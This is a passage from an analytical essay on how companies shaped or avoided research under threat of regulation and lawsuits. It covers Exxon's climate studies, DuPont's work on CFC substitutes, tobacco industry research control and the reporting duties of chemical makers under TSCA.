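The API ran a task force to "monitor and share climate research" from 1979 to 1983, according to Common Dreams (2015), which drew on later reporting by InsideClimate News. Shaw attended for Exxon, alongside representatives of Texaco, Shell and Sohio. By June 1983 the API was sponsoring research to improve climate models, according to a status report by Mobil, then a separate oil company. In public the API was reassuring. *Early oil industry disinformation on global warming* describes a 1980 API publication that cited a study of coal to suggest that the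 country could safely burn more coal and synthetic fuel.

### Why the tanker project stopped

Exxon cancelled the tanker project in 1982. By then it had published one paper, on how the equipment worked, and had not finished processing the measurements. Takahashi used the data in studies published in 1990 and 2009 on how much carbon dioxide the oceans absorb.

Lack of money is the best-documented reason Exxon cut back its climate research. Garvey recalled that the oil market collapsed about two years after Exxon expanded its climate modelling around 1980. The company began laying off staff everywhere and abruptly ended the tanker work. Banerjee and colleagues reported that Exxon's enthusiasm had faded when federal funding fell through. In the mid-1980s, a deeper fall in oil prices led Exxon to lay off more staff, including many of the people working on climate.

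The threat of regulation may also have weakened, giving Exxon less reason to pay for research that would earn it a say in the policy debate. Shaw and McCall (1980) reported in an internal forecast, *CO2 Greenhouse Effect*, that the government planned about ten years of research before it recommended any policy. Ronald Reagan, whose administration was less sympathetic to environmental rules than Jimmy Carter's, became president in January 1981. That May, according to Climate Files, Shaw wrote in a draft statement of Exxon's position that there was "sufficient time to study the problem" before corrective action.

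However, Exxon kept paying for the tanker for at least a year after Shaw and McCall wrote their forecast, so the belief that a law was far off was not enough to end the project straight away. Exxon also kept the climate modelling it had expanded in 1980 and 1981. If it had lost interest because it no longer feared a law, both projects should have suffered. A shortage of money better explains why only the tanker project ended, since modelling needs computers and mathematicians rather than a laboratory on a ship. Modelling may also have been more useful by then. According to Banerjee and colleagues, Exxon increasingly wanted to know when the effects of warming would begin to prompt changes in policy, which it could not learn from ocean samples alone.

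Exxon's plans for the Natuna gas field off Indonesia show that it still had regulation in mind. The field held about 46 trillion cubic feet of usable gas and 154 trillion of other gases, mostly carbon dioxide. John Woodward, who wrote a 1981 report on how releasing these other gases would affect the climate, recalled that Exxon was unsure when carbon dioxide controls would come and how they would affect the project's economics. The company consulted outside climate scientists and modelled the effects of bubbling the waste gas into the sea. The modellers concluded that it would escape into the air within about ten years. Exxon kept studying the problem through the lean years of the 1980s, and directors insisted that the project could not proceed until someone solved it. Some of those directors feared bad publicity more than warming itself, so the threat of regulation was not the only reason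 for the research.

The evidence therefore favours falling oil income and a lack of federal money as the reasons Exxon cut the tanker project in 1982. These reasons are hard to separate from a weaker threat of regulation, because a government that will not pay for carbon dioxide research may also be less likely to regulate carbon dioxide. An internal budget document ranking the tanker against the other projects Exxon cut that year would help.

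### How good the research was

Research begun for defensive reasons could easily be biased. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, tested this by comparing ExxonMobil's forecasts with what happened. They searched 32 internal documents from 1977 to 2002 and 72 scientific papers from 1982 to 2014 for graphs or tables projecting future temperatures, and found 16 projections in 12 documents. Company scientists produced 12 of the projections with their own models, usually in collaboration with academics, and took the other four from outside work.

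The researchers converted the old graphs into numbers and compared each projection with measured temperatures from its publication until 2019, or until the projection ended, if sooner. They counted a projection as consistent if it differed from the observed trend by no more than the statistical uncertainty. They also repeated the test, correcting for wrong guesses about future emissions, to judge the climate model separately from the forecast of fuel use.

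| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Projections consistent with observed warming | 10 of 16 (63%) |
| The same, after correcting for emissions and other influences | 12 of 16 (75%) |
| Average warming in the company's projections | 0.20°C per decade (± 0.04) |
| Average warming in 18 academic and government projections | 0.19°C per decade (± 0.03) |
| Average skill score, company projections | 67% |
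| Average skill score, academic and government projections | 69% |

A skill score of 100% means a perfect forecast, and a score of zero means the forecast did no better than assuming no warming. The often repeated range of "63 to 83%" accurate depends partly on what counts as one forecast. If each graph or table counts as one, however many emissions scenarios it contains, 10 of 12 were consistent.

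Two of the three authors have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies and have supported campaigns for divestment. This matters little for the temperature comparison, since others can repeat it from the same graphs, but it matters more for the paper's contrast between private knowledge and public statements, because the authors chose which statements to quote. The sample also includes only documents that have become public.

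The findings suggest that Exxon's wish to be heard did not distort its science, and may even have protected it. A team that needed to impress university scientists had to avoid obviously slanted work. In 1982 the laboratory manager Roger Cohen reported that Exxon's own modelling agreed with the scientific consensus that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the world by about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. He warned that publication might attract press attention because of Exxon's business, but recommended it on ethical grounds. At least three scientific papers followed in 1983 and 1984.

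ExxonMobil, formed when Exxon merged with Mobil in 1999, has long rejected the charge that it hid what it knew. In 2015 a spokesman, Richard Keil, told InsideClimate News that its scientists' conclusions had always been within the mainstream of the time. Supran and colleagues' figures support that statement, but the researchers argue that executives told the public something different. Keil also maintained that the tanker study "had nothing to do with CO2 emissions", which seems to conflict with Shaw's 1978 letter.

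The company has also defended itself by pointing to the doubts in its old memos. In a 2020 filing in a lawsuit brought by Massachusetts, ExxonMobil quoted Cohen's remark that the predictions of climate models varied considerably. But in the next sentence of his letter, Cohen reported that "a clear scientific consensus" had emerged.

### From research to public doubt

The threat of regulation rose sharply in June 1988, when the NASA scientist James Hansen told the US Senate that global warming had begun. An Exxon memo from that year, quoted by the Senate Budget Committee, noted "the inevitable call for action" and recommended that the company emphasise uncertainty in the science of the greenhouse effect. Exxon did not respond with another tanker project. It helped to found the Global Climate Coalition, a group of large companies that opposed government limits on emissions. In 1997, as governments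 prepared to adopt the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to cut emissions, Exxon's chief executive, Lee Raymond, called climate models "notoriously inaccurate".

The company kept publishing climate research. Supran and colleagues included projections by its scientists from 1994, 1997 and 2003, and Keil counted more than 50 peer-reviewed papers over three decades. But executives' public statements were no longer guided by the research. The company's projections had an uncertainty of about ±21%, close to the ±16% of independent scientists, and all of them ruled out zero human-caused warming. But in 2000 Raymond wrote that science could not yet confirm that fossil fuels had caused significant warming.

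The model may explain why a similar threat led Exxon to begin research in 1979 but to raise doubts in public in 1988. When Shaw made his case, the questions about oceans and forests were still open, and the answers might have helped Exxon. By 1988 the company's own scientists had confirmed the main danger, and another good study would probably have strengthened the case for a law. Exxon also had no easy way to adapt. An internal guide from 1982 had concluded that preventing the warming would require "major reductions in fossil fuel combustion". Stressing uncertainty could still delay a law at little expense.

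That explanation is an inference. The people in charge had also changed, and several scientists who had led the work, including Cohen and Flannery, later became public sceptics. Cohen said he changed his mind because he had looked more closely at the evidence.

### DuPont's search for CFC substitutes

DuPont, whose Freon Shaw had taken as a warning, had a better option. In the mid-1970s it made more than half of American CFCs. After two chemists argued in 1974 that these gases would destroy ozone, the company did two kinds of defensive research. It joined other producers in putting $3–5 million into academic studies of the theory, while asking Congress and regulators to wait two or three years for the results. It also began to look for substitutes.

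*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) traces how the substitute research rose and fell with the prospect of further rules. DuPont gave its own account in a September 1986 position statement. Together, the two sources provide a rough timeline.

| Period | Prospect of new American rules | DuPont's work on substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1970s | Agencies move to phase out CFCs in most spray cans | Research begins |
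| 1980 | The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposes to extend limits to other uses | DuPont publishes its findings |
| Early 1980s | Estimates of ozone loss fall and the Reagan administration shows little interest | DuPont withdraws funding |
| 1986 | The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole revives calls for deep cuts | DuPont updates the work and supports a limit on world emissions |

DuPont's research stopped in about 1980, but the exact year is uncertain. The commonly given date, 1980, is when the company published its results. Maxwell and Briscoe say only that the research lost its funding in the early 1980s. *Du Pont*, a critical case study by the campaign group Greenpeace, puts the loss after Reagan took office, which would mean 1981 or later. The date of the company's return to the research, 1986, is more certain. In June, two DuPont scientists began a review which concluded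 that continued growth in CFC production would significantly reduce ozone. In September, the company announced that it had updated its earlier work on substitutes and could introduce them in volume in about five years, given the right incentives.

Richard Heckert, DuPont's chairman later in the decade, blamed the market for the pause, saying that customers would not buy the more expensive substitutes while ordinary CFCs were available. But a rule against CFCs would have created those customers, so his explanation conflicts less with the regulatory one than it seems to. In 1986 DuPont wrote that neither the market nor regulatory policy had provided the necessary incentives.

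The state of the science is a more serious alternative explanation. Around 1980 the National Academy of Sciences predicted ozone losses of about 16%, but its 1982 and 1983 reports suggested only 2–4%. After those reports, a company concerned only about the hazard might also have cut its spending on substitutes. The ozone hole then changed the science and the politics at the same time.

DuPont continued to study the hazard. In the early 1980s, when the threat of regulation was low, it hired an atmospheric scientist, Mac McFarland, who took part in the 1986 review. Changes in that threat seem to have most affected the expensive work of preparing to comply.

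By 1986 DuPont also stood to profit from regulation of CFCs. Ordinary CFCs earned little because the spray-can market had collapsed, leaving too many factories. The company expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and few rivals had the skill to make them. Exxon had no comparable substitute for oil. DuPont was less ready to act on the hazards of PFOA, a chemical used to make Teflon.

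### Testing whether regulation was the cause

Exxon's programme began as Washington was taking an interest in carbon dioxide. But federal research money was also becoming available, oil profits were high and a new head of research, Edward David, was encouraging ambitious projects, so timing alone does not show that the threat of regulation prompted the programme. The timing is stronger evidence for DuPont, whose funding fell and then recovered along with the threat, although estimates of the harm moved in the same direction.

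Exxon's documents are strongest as evidence of the stated reasons for research. In a private memo of November 1979, Shaw wrote plainly that a law was likely. Bradley (2025), in *"Exxon Knew" as Historical Fallacy*, objects that employees' memos are not company policy, referring to another Exxon memo from 1979 that critics often cite. The objection has some force against Shaw's memo too, since he was asking for a programme rather than announcing one. It has less force against the tanker project, which needed the cooperation of three Exxon companies and, as Garvey understood it, had the corporate board's approval.

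Exxon's choice among hazards makes the threat of a law look less decisive. Shaw thought that legislation might come in any of eight areas, but the company had committed itself only to the greenhouse study. Studying carbon dioxide had advantages that studying the other hazards may not have had, including possible federal funding and a use for Exxon's ships. Werthamer also credited Shaw's persistence and said the tanker project would not have happened without him.

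Mobil sold similar products and faced much the same prospect of American regulation, but it did not start its own research programme. In a 1983 report, its environmental staff warned that the government might restrict fossil fuels if the greenhouse effect became an urgent national concern. They recommended that the company follow others' research and support government studies. The threat of a law was therefore not enough to make an oil company do its own research, though by 1983 oil companies had less money and the threat may have been weaker.

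CFC makers offer a better comparison because American and European producers worked under different laws. European governments rejected the American approach to spray cans, and producers such as Britain's ICI went on selling CFCs for that use. When DuPont came out in favour of international limits in 1986, European producers suspected that it had made a breakthrough in substitutes. This suggests that they thought they were behind, as one would expect if stricter American rules had pushed DuPont to prepare. However, Maxwell and Briscoe do not compare research budgets. Figures for what DuPont and ICI each spent on substitutes between 1975 and 1986 would be a much stronger test.

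## Research steered toward other causes and put under lawyers: tobacco companies

American cigarette makers could face lawsuits from people who believed smoking had made them ill, a danger that Exxon's early climate researchers did not face. Lawsuits against groups of cigarette makers began in March 1954. For decades afterwards, the companies funded a lot of research while telling the public that the link between smoking and disease was unproven. They paid for studies that drew attention away from smoking, moved or closed work that looked dangerous to them, and put some studies under the control of lawyers. Fear of lawsuits explains most of this better than the threat of regulation does. The main exception is the companies' research on second-hand smoke.

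### The Council for Tobacco Research

In 1954 the heads of the biggest American tobacco companies and John Hill, who ran a public relations firm, set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, Hill convinced them to support science rather than shun it, and to use it to create doubt. Smokers who heard that scientists were still studying whether smoking was harmful might conclude that nobody knew yet.

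The Council's main programme gave grants to university scientists. The companies later defended it in Philip Morris USA's *Corrected Post-Trial Brief of Joint Defendants* (2005). By their count, the Council spent over $300 million on 1,335 grants between 1954 and 1999, and the grants led to at least 6,400 scientific publications. A board of scientists from outside the industry chose the projects. Some grantees published evidence linking smoking to disease. Official documents cited the Council's research hundreds of times. These included the Surgeon General's reports, the government's main reviews of the subject.

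Those figures make it hard to dismiss the whole programme as a diversion. But a sponsor can steer a field by choosing which questions to fund, without interfering with any scientist's work. Someone who studies how heredity affects lung cancer may work honestly and publish everything, and still give cigarette makers another cause to point to.

In 1978 the Council's legal counsel advised against funding a study of nicotine's effects on the central nervous system. Sheldon Sommers, a member of the scientific board, protested in a letter that the organisation might as well become the "Council for Legally Permitted Tobacco Research", or CLIPT. The Council funded the study two months later. The companies reasonably cited the funding as evidence of the board's independence, but Sommers's letter is also evidence that lawyers were trying to influence the science.

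They had much more control over the "special projects", which the Council ran from 1966 to 1990 under a separate budget. The scientific board had no part in approving them. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995), published in the medical journal JAMA, examined papers from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson and its parent, British American Tobacco, many of them from an anonymous source. It found that industry lawyers helped select the research and that scientific merit played little part. The companies then used the results for publicity, to draw attention away from the dangers of smoking, and to influence policymakers.

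Philip Morris USA and the other defendants replied that the special projects were good research by independent scientists. They also said they had funded the projects "for litigation and regulatory purposes". The Council asked the scientists to acknowledge its support with the words "Special Project", but a journal reader would hardly have guessed from those words that lawyers had helped to choose the study.

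### Indoor air and smoking at work

In the 1980s, evidence grew that tobacco smoke also harms people near the smoker, and limits on workplace smoking became more likely. In 1988, three cigarette makers founded the Center for Indoor Air Research, whose broad subject allowed it to fund work on many pollutants besides smoke.

*Tobacco Industry Efforts to Respond to Smoke-Free Policies in Multi-Unit Housing* describes how this worked for childhood asthma. In the 1990s Philip Morris collected studies that linked children's breathing problems to damp homes, infections, heredity and gas cooking, so that it could deny that smoke in the home was a danger. The Center took the same approach and funded research that played down the effect of smoke on people in inner-city housing. Such studies can be useful to a cigarette maker even when they are correct, and they can be hard to attack because damp and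 gas cooking may well harm children too.

The Center also paid for research on smoke itself. In 1994 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) proposed a rule that would have restricted smoking in most workplaces. *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study* (Barnes, Hammond and Glantz, 2006) used internal documents to trace the origins of that study, which measured Americans' exposure to smoke at home and at work. It concluded that the industry wanted data showing that exposure at work was negligible, to stop OSHA from regulating workplace smoking. R.J. Reynolds, one of the largest cigarette makers, was heavily involved in controlling the study and did not fully disclose its role.

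The study's definition of a "smoking workplace" helped to produce a low figure. It included workplaces that confined smoking to certain areas, and even some where the researchers saw nobody smoking. Suppose that 20 workers in offices with unrestricted smoking each breathe 30 units of smoke, and 80 workers in offices with restrictions each breathe 2 units. The average for all 100 is 7.6 units, about a quarter of what people breathe in the smokiest offices, even though every measurement is accurate. (The figures are invented.)

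From 1996 the industry argued that workplace restrictions were unnecessary, citing the study's conclusion that people were exposed to less smoke at work than at home. But when Barnes and colleagues sorted the data by whether people lived with a smoker, they found that a smoke-free workplace would halve the total exposure of those who did and remove nearly all of it for most others. OSHA withdrew its proposal in 2001, but it is unclear whether the study influenced that decision.

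Because OSHA was ready to act, as in case B of the model, the industry had a strong reason to pay for a study and to choose a design likely to reassure.

### Philip Morris's laboratory in Germany

Philip Morris wanted to research some questions without publicity. In 1970 its head of research, Helmut Wakeham, recommended buying INBIFO, a laboratory in Cologne that already worked for the company. One of his reasons was that Philip Morris could do work there that it was reluctant to do in the United States. The company bought INBIFO in 1971 through a Swiss subsidiary.

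*The whole truth and nothing but the truth?* (Diethelm, Rielle and McKee, 2004) reconstructs from company documents how Philip Morris hid its connection with the research. A Swedish professor acted as coordinator and summarised the laboratory's reports before sending them to the United States. Some senior executives knew about the arrangement, but many people in the company did not.

INBIFO published only a small part of its work. Its unpublished reports contained evidence that sidestream smoke, which drifts from the burning end of a cigarette, is more toxic than the mainstream smoke that the smoker draws in. Bystanders breathe mostly sidestream smoke, so this evidence would have been important to a regulator considering workplace limits. Much of what INBIFO did publish was more convenient for the industry.

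Fear of workplace smoking rules probably did not prompt Philip Morris to buy INBIFO in 1971, because such rules were not yet a serious prospect. That fear more plausibly explains why the company kept the later sidestream results private. INBIFO is also a poor example of strategic ignorance, since Philip Morris went to considerable trouble to learn the facts but did not want others to learn them.

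### DeNoble's rats

In 1980 Philip Morris hired Victor DeNoble, an experimental psychologist, to set up a laboratory in Richmond, Virginia. The company wanted a substitute for nicotine that would have the same effect on the brain but do less harm to the heart, so that it could sell a safer cigarette that people would still want to smoke. DeNoble therefore needed a way to measure how rewarding a substance was.

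*Written Direct Testimony of Victor J. DeNoble, II, Ph.D.* describes the experiment DeNoble's team developed. The researchers put a tube into a rat's vein and placed the rat in a chamber with two levers. One lever did nothing, and the other delivered a dose of nicotine. Nicotine was a "reinforcer" if the rat pressed the second lever more and more often and kept doing so.

Earlier researchers had used food to encourage rats to press for nicotine, so they could not be sure that nicotine alone was the reward. DeNoble's team used no food and gave each dose over 3–4 seconds rather than 11–13. The rats still pressed for nicotine, and pressed more often when each dose was smaller. They stopped when given a drug that blocked nicotine's effects in the brain, but carried on when given one that blocked them only in the rest of the body, so the reward came from nicotine's effects in the brain.

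The result did not prove that nicotine is addictive. DeNoble had not designed the experiment to test for addiction. He called nicotine a weak reinforcer in rats, which would work harder for cocaine. But a federal drug-abuse institute used the same basic procedure to judge whether people were likely to abuse a drug.

Philip Morris based its decisions about publication on what the studies found. DeNoble's team also discovered that rats accustomed to nicotine showed no change in behaviour when the supply stopped. At the time, scientists regarded withdrawal symptoms as a classic sign of drug dependence, so this result suited the company. DeNoble testified that it was the only study the company encouraged him to publish.

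The lever experiment had a more complicated history:

| Date | What happened to the lever study |
|---|---|
| January 1983 | Philip Morris allows DeNoble to submit it to the journal *Psychopharmacology*, which later accepts it |
| July 1983 | Managers tell him to withdraw it, two months before publication |
| April 1984 | The company closes the laboratory |
| May 1985 | The company refuses him permission to publish |
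| 1986 | He submits it again without permission, then withdraws it after a company lawyer threatens action |

Lawyers had arrived at the laboratory in early 1983 and spent about six months reviewing and copying its files. Managers told the scientists that the industry faced the threat of lawsuits. Some of the laboratory's work was on acetaldehyde, another substance in smoke, which strengthened nicotine's effect on the rats. That September the company considered moving this work to Switzerland, or dismissing the scientists and hiring them back as an independent laboratory. It still wanted the results, but managers worried about how outsiders would interpret them.

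In January 1984 the company told DeNoble to expand the laboratory. On April 5 it told him to switch off the equipment and kill the animals. He was told that the work was inconsistent with the industry's position in litigation.

Philip Morris declined to discuss the lever study when a congressman released it in 1994, according to Deseret News' *Firm Forced Withdrawal of '83 Study on Nicotine*. The company said it had not censored DeNoble's research in general and that some of his nicotine studies had been published. In court, the tobacco companies later called him a fired employee who might lie for revenge. Letters from the company support his account of the ban on publication, but his account of the reason given for the closure has less support beyond his own word.

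### Gaining legal privilege over research

Besides legal privilege, American law protects "work product", meaning papers prepared for a lawsuit. An ordinary laboratory report qualifies for neither protection. A company that wants to keep such a report out of court may therefore try to present it as part of its lawyers' work.

The Brown & Williamson papers include a 1979 plan by J. Kendrick Wells, a company lawyer, for receiving scientific reports from British American Tobacco without having to hand them over to people who sued Brown & Williamson. Wells suggested that the two companies describe the reports as material for defending lawsuits, and that the law department control access to them. He thought continuing control by the law department gave the company its best argument that the reports were privileged. A false label would have been a weaker argument, so the wish for secrecy gave lawyers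 a reason to take real control of the research.

Guardino and Daynard (2007) searched tobacco industry papers and court records and found that company lawyers had vetted scientific work and told scientists not to publish results that might be damaging. The law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon wrote an analysis of DeNoble's studies for Philip Morris, and SourceWatch lists it under the confidential heading *Attorney Work Product For Use of Counsel Only*.

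Lawyers also worried about how employees described the science. In 1970 David Hardy, a partner at the same firm, wrote to Brown & Williamson about the legal risk of remarks suggesting that its staff believed smoking caused disease. Taylor's *Tobacco Lawyers and the Case For Cover-up Reform* describes the letter and a Committee of Counsel through which the companies' senior lawyers took charge of finding scientists to do research and testify. A federal judge later concluded that this was an attempt to abuse legal privilege.

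In a New York case, the cigarette maker Liggett and other companies argued that the disputed papers on special projects contained no concealed scientific findings, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York (1997). That may be true of those papers, but privilege can also hide why a company chose one study over another, which outsiders need to know to recognise diversionary research.

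### What the court found in 2006

The US government sued the main cigarette makers in 1999 under a law against organised fraud. In August 2006 the judge ruled in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.* (Kessler, 2006) that they had defrauded consumers in most, but not all, of the areas the government alleged. She found that different companies at different times had "suppressed, concealed, and terminated scientific research" (quoted in Blackstone Today's *DOJ's RICO Win Against Tobacco*, 2009). The motives she gave included protecting the companies in lawsuits and avoiding regulation.

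The Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* reported that the judge found no proof for the government's claim that the companies had deliberately chosen not to sell less hazardous cigarettes. An appeals court upheld the findings in part, and in 2010 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

The companies had disputed the facts, arguing that the government had grouped together unrelated acts by separate firms. They also argued that withholding research was not fraud unless it involved false statements meant to get money from consumers. This legal argument matters beyond tobacco because a company can stop a study without lying to anyone about it.

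The companies also argued that their 1998 settlement with the states had already dealt with the problem. The settlement closed the Council for Tobacco Research and the Center for Indoor Air Research, and barred cigarette makers from agreeing with one another to suppress research on smoking and health. But that ban covers only agreements between manufacturers, so it would not have stopped Philip Morris from closing DeNoble's laboratory on its own.

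### Lawsuits and regulation as motives

For most of these decisions, the documents give more direct evidence of a fear of lawsuits than of a fear of regulation. Managers mentioned litigation when lawyers copied DeNoble's files and when the laboratory closed. Wells and Hardy were also writing about litigation. A general finding that the companies wanted to avoid both lawsuits and regulation does not establish that the threat of regulation caused any particular decision.

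DeNoble's testimony contains one hint of a fear of regulation. In November 1983 a company lawyer, Fred Newman, watched the rats and asked whether a government agency would use the same procedure to demonstrate addiction. When DeNoble said it would, Newman replied, "Dammit, you've made us into a pharmaceutical company!" Newman may have been thinking of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs.

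The remark made legal sense. In the 1990s the FDA's commissioner, David Kessler (not the judge), tried to bring cigarettes under the agency's control. Kessler (2004) explained in *Written Direct Testimony* that the agency had to gather evidence that the companies intended nicotine to affect the body. A company laboratory that searched for substitutes with nicotine's effect on the brain could supply such evidence, whatever its experiments found. DeNoble gave the FDA an affidavit in 1994. But when Philip Morris closed the laboratory, the agency was not pursuing cigarettes in this way, while the threat of lawsuits was immediate. The threat of regulation may have added to the company's worries without being the deciding reason for the closure.

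For second-hand smoke, lawsuits were probably a smaller threat to the companies than regulation. The 16 Cities Study was aimed at a particular agency and rule. A ban on smoking at work would affect every cigarette maker at once, while a waiter with lung disease would struggle to show whose cigarettes had caused it, though flight attendants did sue the industry in 1991.

Philip Morris also began a research programme because it anticipated rules on cigarette ingredients. *The Toxic Effects of Cigarette Additives. Philip Morris' Project Mix Reconsidered* (Wertz, Kyriss and colleagues, 2011) examines that programme. Early results suggested that additives made smoke more toxic and increased the amount of particles in it. The company's scientists then changed the analysis to report toxicity relative to the quantity of particles. If additives raise both toxicity and particles by a fifth, this ratio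 does not change, even though the smoker takes in more toxins and more particles. The animal experiments also used few rats, so they could easily have missed real harm.

### How common is diversion outside tobacco?

The widest survey of the question is a scoping review by Fabbri and colleagues (2018), *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda*, which collected 36 studies from several fields. Nineteen compared research topics across sponsors and found that companies tended to favour work on products and activities that could make money. Seven used internal documents and described companies reshaping whole fields around topics that supported their legal and policy positions. The other ten questioned researchers, who were generally aware that funding might influence their priorities.

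The review is good evidence that sponsors affect what scientists study, but weaker evidence of diversion. A drug company that funds research on drugs rather than exercise may simply want something to sell. The seven document studies come closest to showing motive, but they rely on the same kind of lopsided archives as the tobacco research. None of these totals is an estimate of how often regulation was the reason.

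*The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes another study by Fabbri's group, of projects sponsored by the food industry. About 40% of the projects concerned lack of physical activity, while 10% concerned highly processed food. Like Coca-Cola's preference for research on exercise, this difference is consistent with an attempt to shift the blame for obesity, but it does not establish the motive.

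Other researchers have found little distortion. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* notes that studies of university research disagree about whether commercial ties skew its agenda. Many of these studies rely on interviews or surveys, but scientists may not notice what influences their choices. Studies that track only direct payments can also miss companies' wider effect on which subjects seem worth pursuing.

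The sugar industry set up a research foundation in 1943, before the tobacco industry had one. In 1954 the foundation's first scientific director, Robert Hockett, became associate scientific director of the new tobacco committee. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* suggests that Hockett was well placed to pass on methods for influencing science, though the job change alone does not establish that he did.

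The sugar foundation's decision in 1970 to stop funding Project 259, a rat study, looks more like the closure of DeNoble's laboratory than like steering research toward other causes. A high-sugar diet had lowered blood fats in rats raised without gut bacteria, but the researchers had yet to expose the same rats to bacteria and see whether their blood fats rose.

Kearns and colleagues found that the foundation, despite its low opinion of the project, was still describing the results in an internal report in 1974. The foundation interpreted them as showing that sugar raised blood fats in rats with ordinary gut bacteria. Kearns and her colleagues could find no published version of the results.

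The sums also cast some doubt on the industry's explanation that the project was late and over budget. The foundation had provided $29,304 over 27 months. At that average rate, the 12 weeks needed to finish would have cost about $3,000.

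## Duties to report what a test finds: chemical makers

When Philip Morris closed Victor DeNoble's laboratory in 1984, it did not have to report the results of his rat experiments to any regulator. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which does not cover tobacco, requires chemical makers to report evidence that a chemical poses a substantial risk. Until 2016, however, the act gave the government only weak power to make companies look for such evidence, and a company that had never tested a chemical usually had nothing to report about it.

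### A reporting duty without a testing duty

The reporting duty is in section 8(e) of the act, which took effect in January 1977. A company must immediately inform the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) when it obtains information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that one of its chemicals presents a substantial risk to health or the environment. The only exception is information the company knows the EPA already has.

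EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991) explains how the agency interpreted this duty. Evidence can be reportable even if it is preliminary or inconclusive. If a chemical causes tumours or birth defects in animals, the company should report the result even if it believes nobody is exposed to the chemical. A company therefore can't easily avoid the duty by stopping a study halfway, because the early results may already be reportable, but it can avoid the duty by never starting the study.

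EPA could order companies to test a chemical under section 4 of the Toxic Substances Control Act. But before 2016 it usually had to show that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk, so it needed some evidence of danger before it could demand more. It also had to issue a formal rule, which was slow and expensive. The standard for restricting a chemical was higher still. EPA had to show that the chemical "presents or will present" an unreasonable risk, as Rawson's *A Practitioner's Guide to the Toxic Substances Control Act* explains.

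Suppose the tent-spray firm and a rival use different solvents, and nobody has tested either. The firm then tests its solvent on rats and finds lung damage. It has to report the result at once, and EPA now has grounds to order more tests or start work on a restriction. The rival has nothing to report, and EPA has no evidence it could use to make the rival test. The firm that tested may lose customers to a rival whose solvent is just as harmful.

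New chemicals raised the same problem. A company had to notify EPA at least 90 days before making one and hand over any safety data it had, but it did not have to generate new data. In the act's early years, about half of these notices contained no toxicity data. Wagner (2004), in *Commons Ignorance*, calls the arrangement a "vicious circle of ignorance". EPA partly addressed this by listing 45 families of chemicals whose molecular structure gave it reason to suspect harm and requiring tests on new members.

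The act also let EPA order tests on a chemical without finding that it might be harmful, as Judge Garwood noted in a 1990 appeals court ruling. EPA could do this if companies made the chemical in large quantities and many people were likely to come into contact with it. EPA seldom used either power. By June 1991, companies had supplied all the required test data for only 22 chemicals, according to GAO, the office that audits federal agencies for Congress.

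### Wagner's argument

Wagner argues that American environmental law gives many manufacturers and polluters good reason not to find out what harm they cause. The law seldom requires them to study it, and if they do so anyway and find harm, they face more regulation.

Part of her argument comes from the legal scholar Mary Lyndon, who explained why the market gives companies little reason to test for long-term harm. The tests are expensive, and customers rarely reward a company for a safety claim they cannot check. Good and bad results also have unequal effects, as in case A of the earlier model. A clean test on rats rules out only a few kinds of harm from one kind of exposure, but a finding of cancer damages the product even if nobody knows how it applies to people.

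The courts add to the problem, because people who sue must usually prove that the product injured them, and without research they may have no case. Wagner cites the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive that had been on sale for almost three years when the company's own project coordinator wrote that it was time to collect data on how conditions in the womb affected the device. Companies can also benefit from ignorance when they challenge a rule. In 1997 a court rejected EPA's decision to add a chemical called DMP to the list of pollutants that factories must report. The only two available studies came from the Soviet Union in the 1960s and were poorly documented.

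If Wagner is right, companies will rarely test voluntarily. GAO's *Chemical Regulation* (2005) supports this, reporting that companies generally did not test new chemicals unless EPA required it. *Toxic Ignorance*, a 1997 report by the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, found that many chemicals already sold in large quantities lacked even basic safety data. But it counted only publicly available data, so companies may have had some of the missing studies in their files.

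Wagner's claim that evidence of harm leads to regulation is harder to support. GAO's *Toxic Substances* (1991) examined 13 chemicals that companies had tested under EPA's programme. EPA had found three of them harmful but had not regulated those three. If EPA rarely regulated even chemicals it had found harmful, companies had less reason to fear regulation than she suggests, and lawsuits may explain more of their reluctance to test. They could still have feared that EPA would act on a particular result.

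Wagner accepts that companies have an incentive to do research, rather than avoid it, when the law already presumes harm. EPA normally assumes that even a tiny dose of a cancer-causing chemical carries some risk. Research can hardly make that assumption worse for a manufacturer, so companies have paid for studies of how chemicals cause cancer, including work on chloroform that suggested low doses were safe.

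Juries can have a similar effect. The maker of Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, had done little safety testing before selling it, and lost early lawsuits over birth defects. Research on the drug then increased and indicated that it caused birth defects extremely rarely, if at all. Ignorance was expensive for this company, so Wagner's argument applies less well to companies whose critics already suspect them.

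### The amnesty of 1991–92

By 1991, EPA suspected that companies had unreported studies that they should have submitted. In recent enforcement cases, it had found that some had discounted serious results, such as tumours in rats, after weighing them against other evidence. Companies replied that EPA had changed its interpretation of the law and that its heavy penalties discouraged them from searching their old files. EPA denied changing its interpretation but accepted that it needed to encourage companies to search.

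The maximum fine was then $25,000 for each day a report was late. In theory, a company that found and reported a ten-year-old study could owe about $91 million. EPA offered instead to charge companies that audited their files $15,000 for each study of effects in humans and $6,000 for any other, up to a total of $1 million. That April, EPA (1991) eased the terms by agreeing that, if a company broke the rule again, everything it had submitted would count as a single earlier violation.

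Companies handed over more than 10,000 studies under the amnesty, according to *Unreasonable Risk*, an investigation of the chemical industry. The journalist Dan Fagin gave the same figure in an interview with Multinational Monitor and noted that manufacturers had long said they never withheld such studies. EPA posted 481 section 8(e) reports from companies in 2017 and 569 in 2018, according to The Intercept (2021). At that rate, it would take about nineteen years to reach 10,000.

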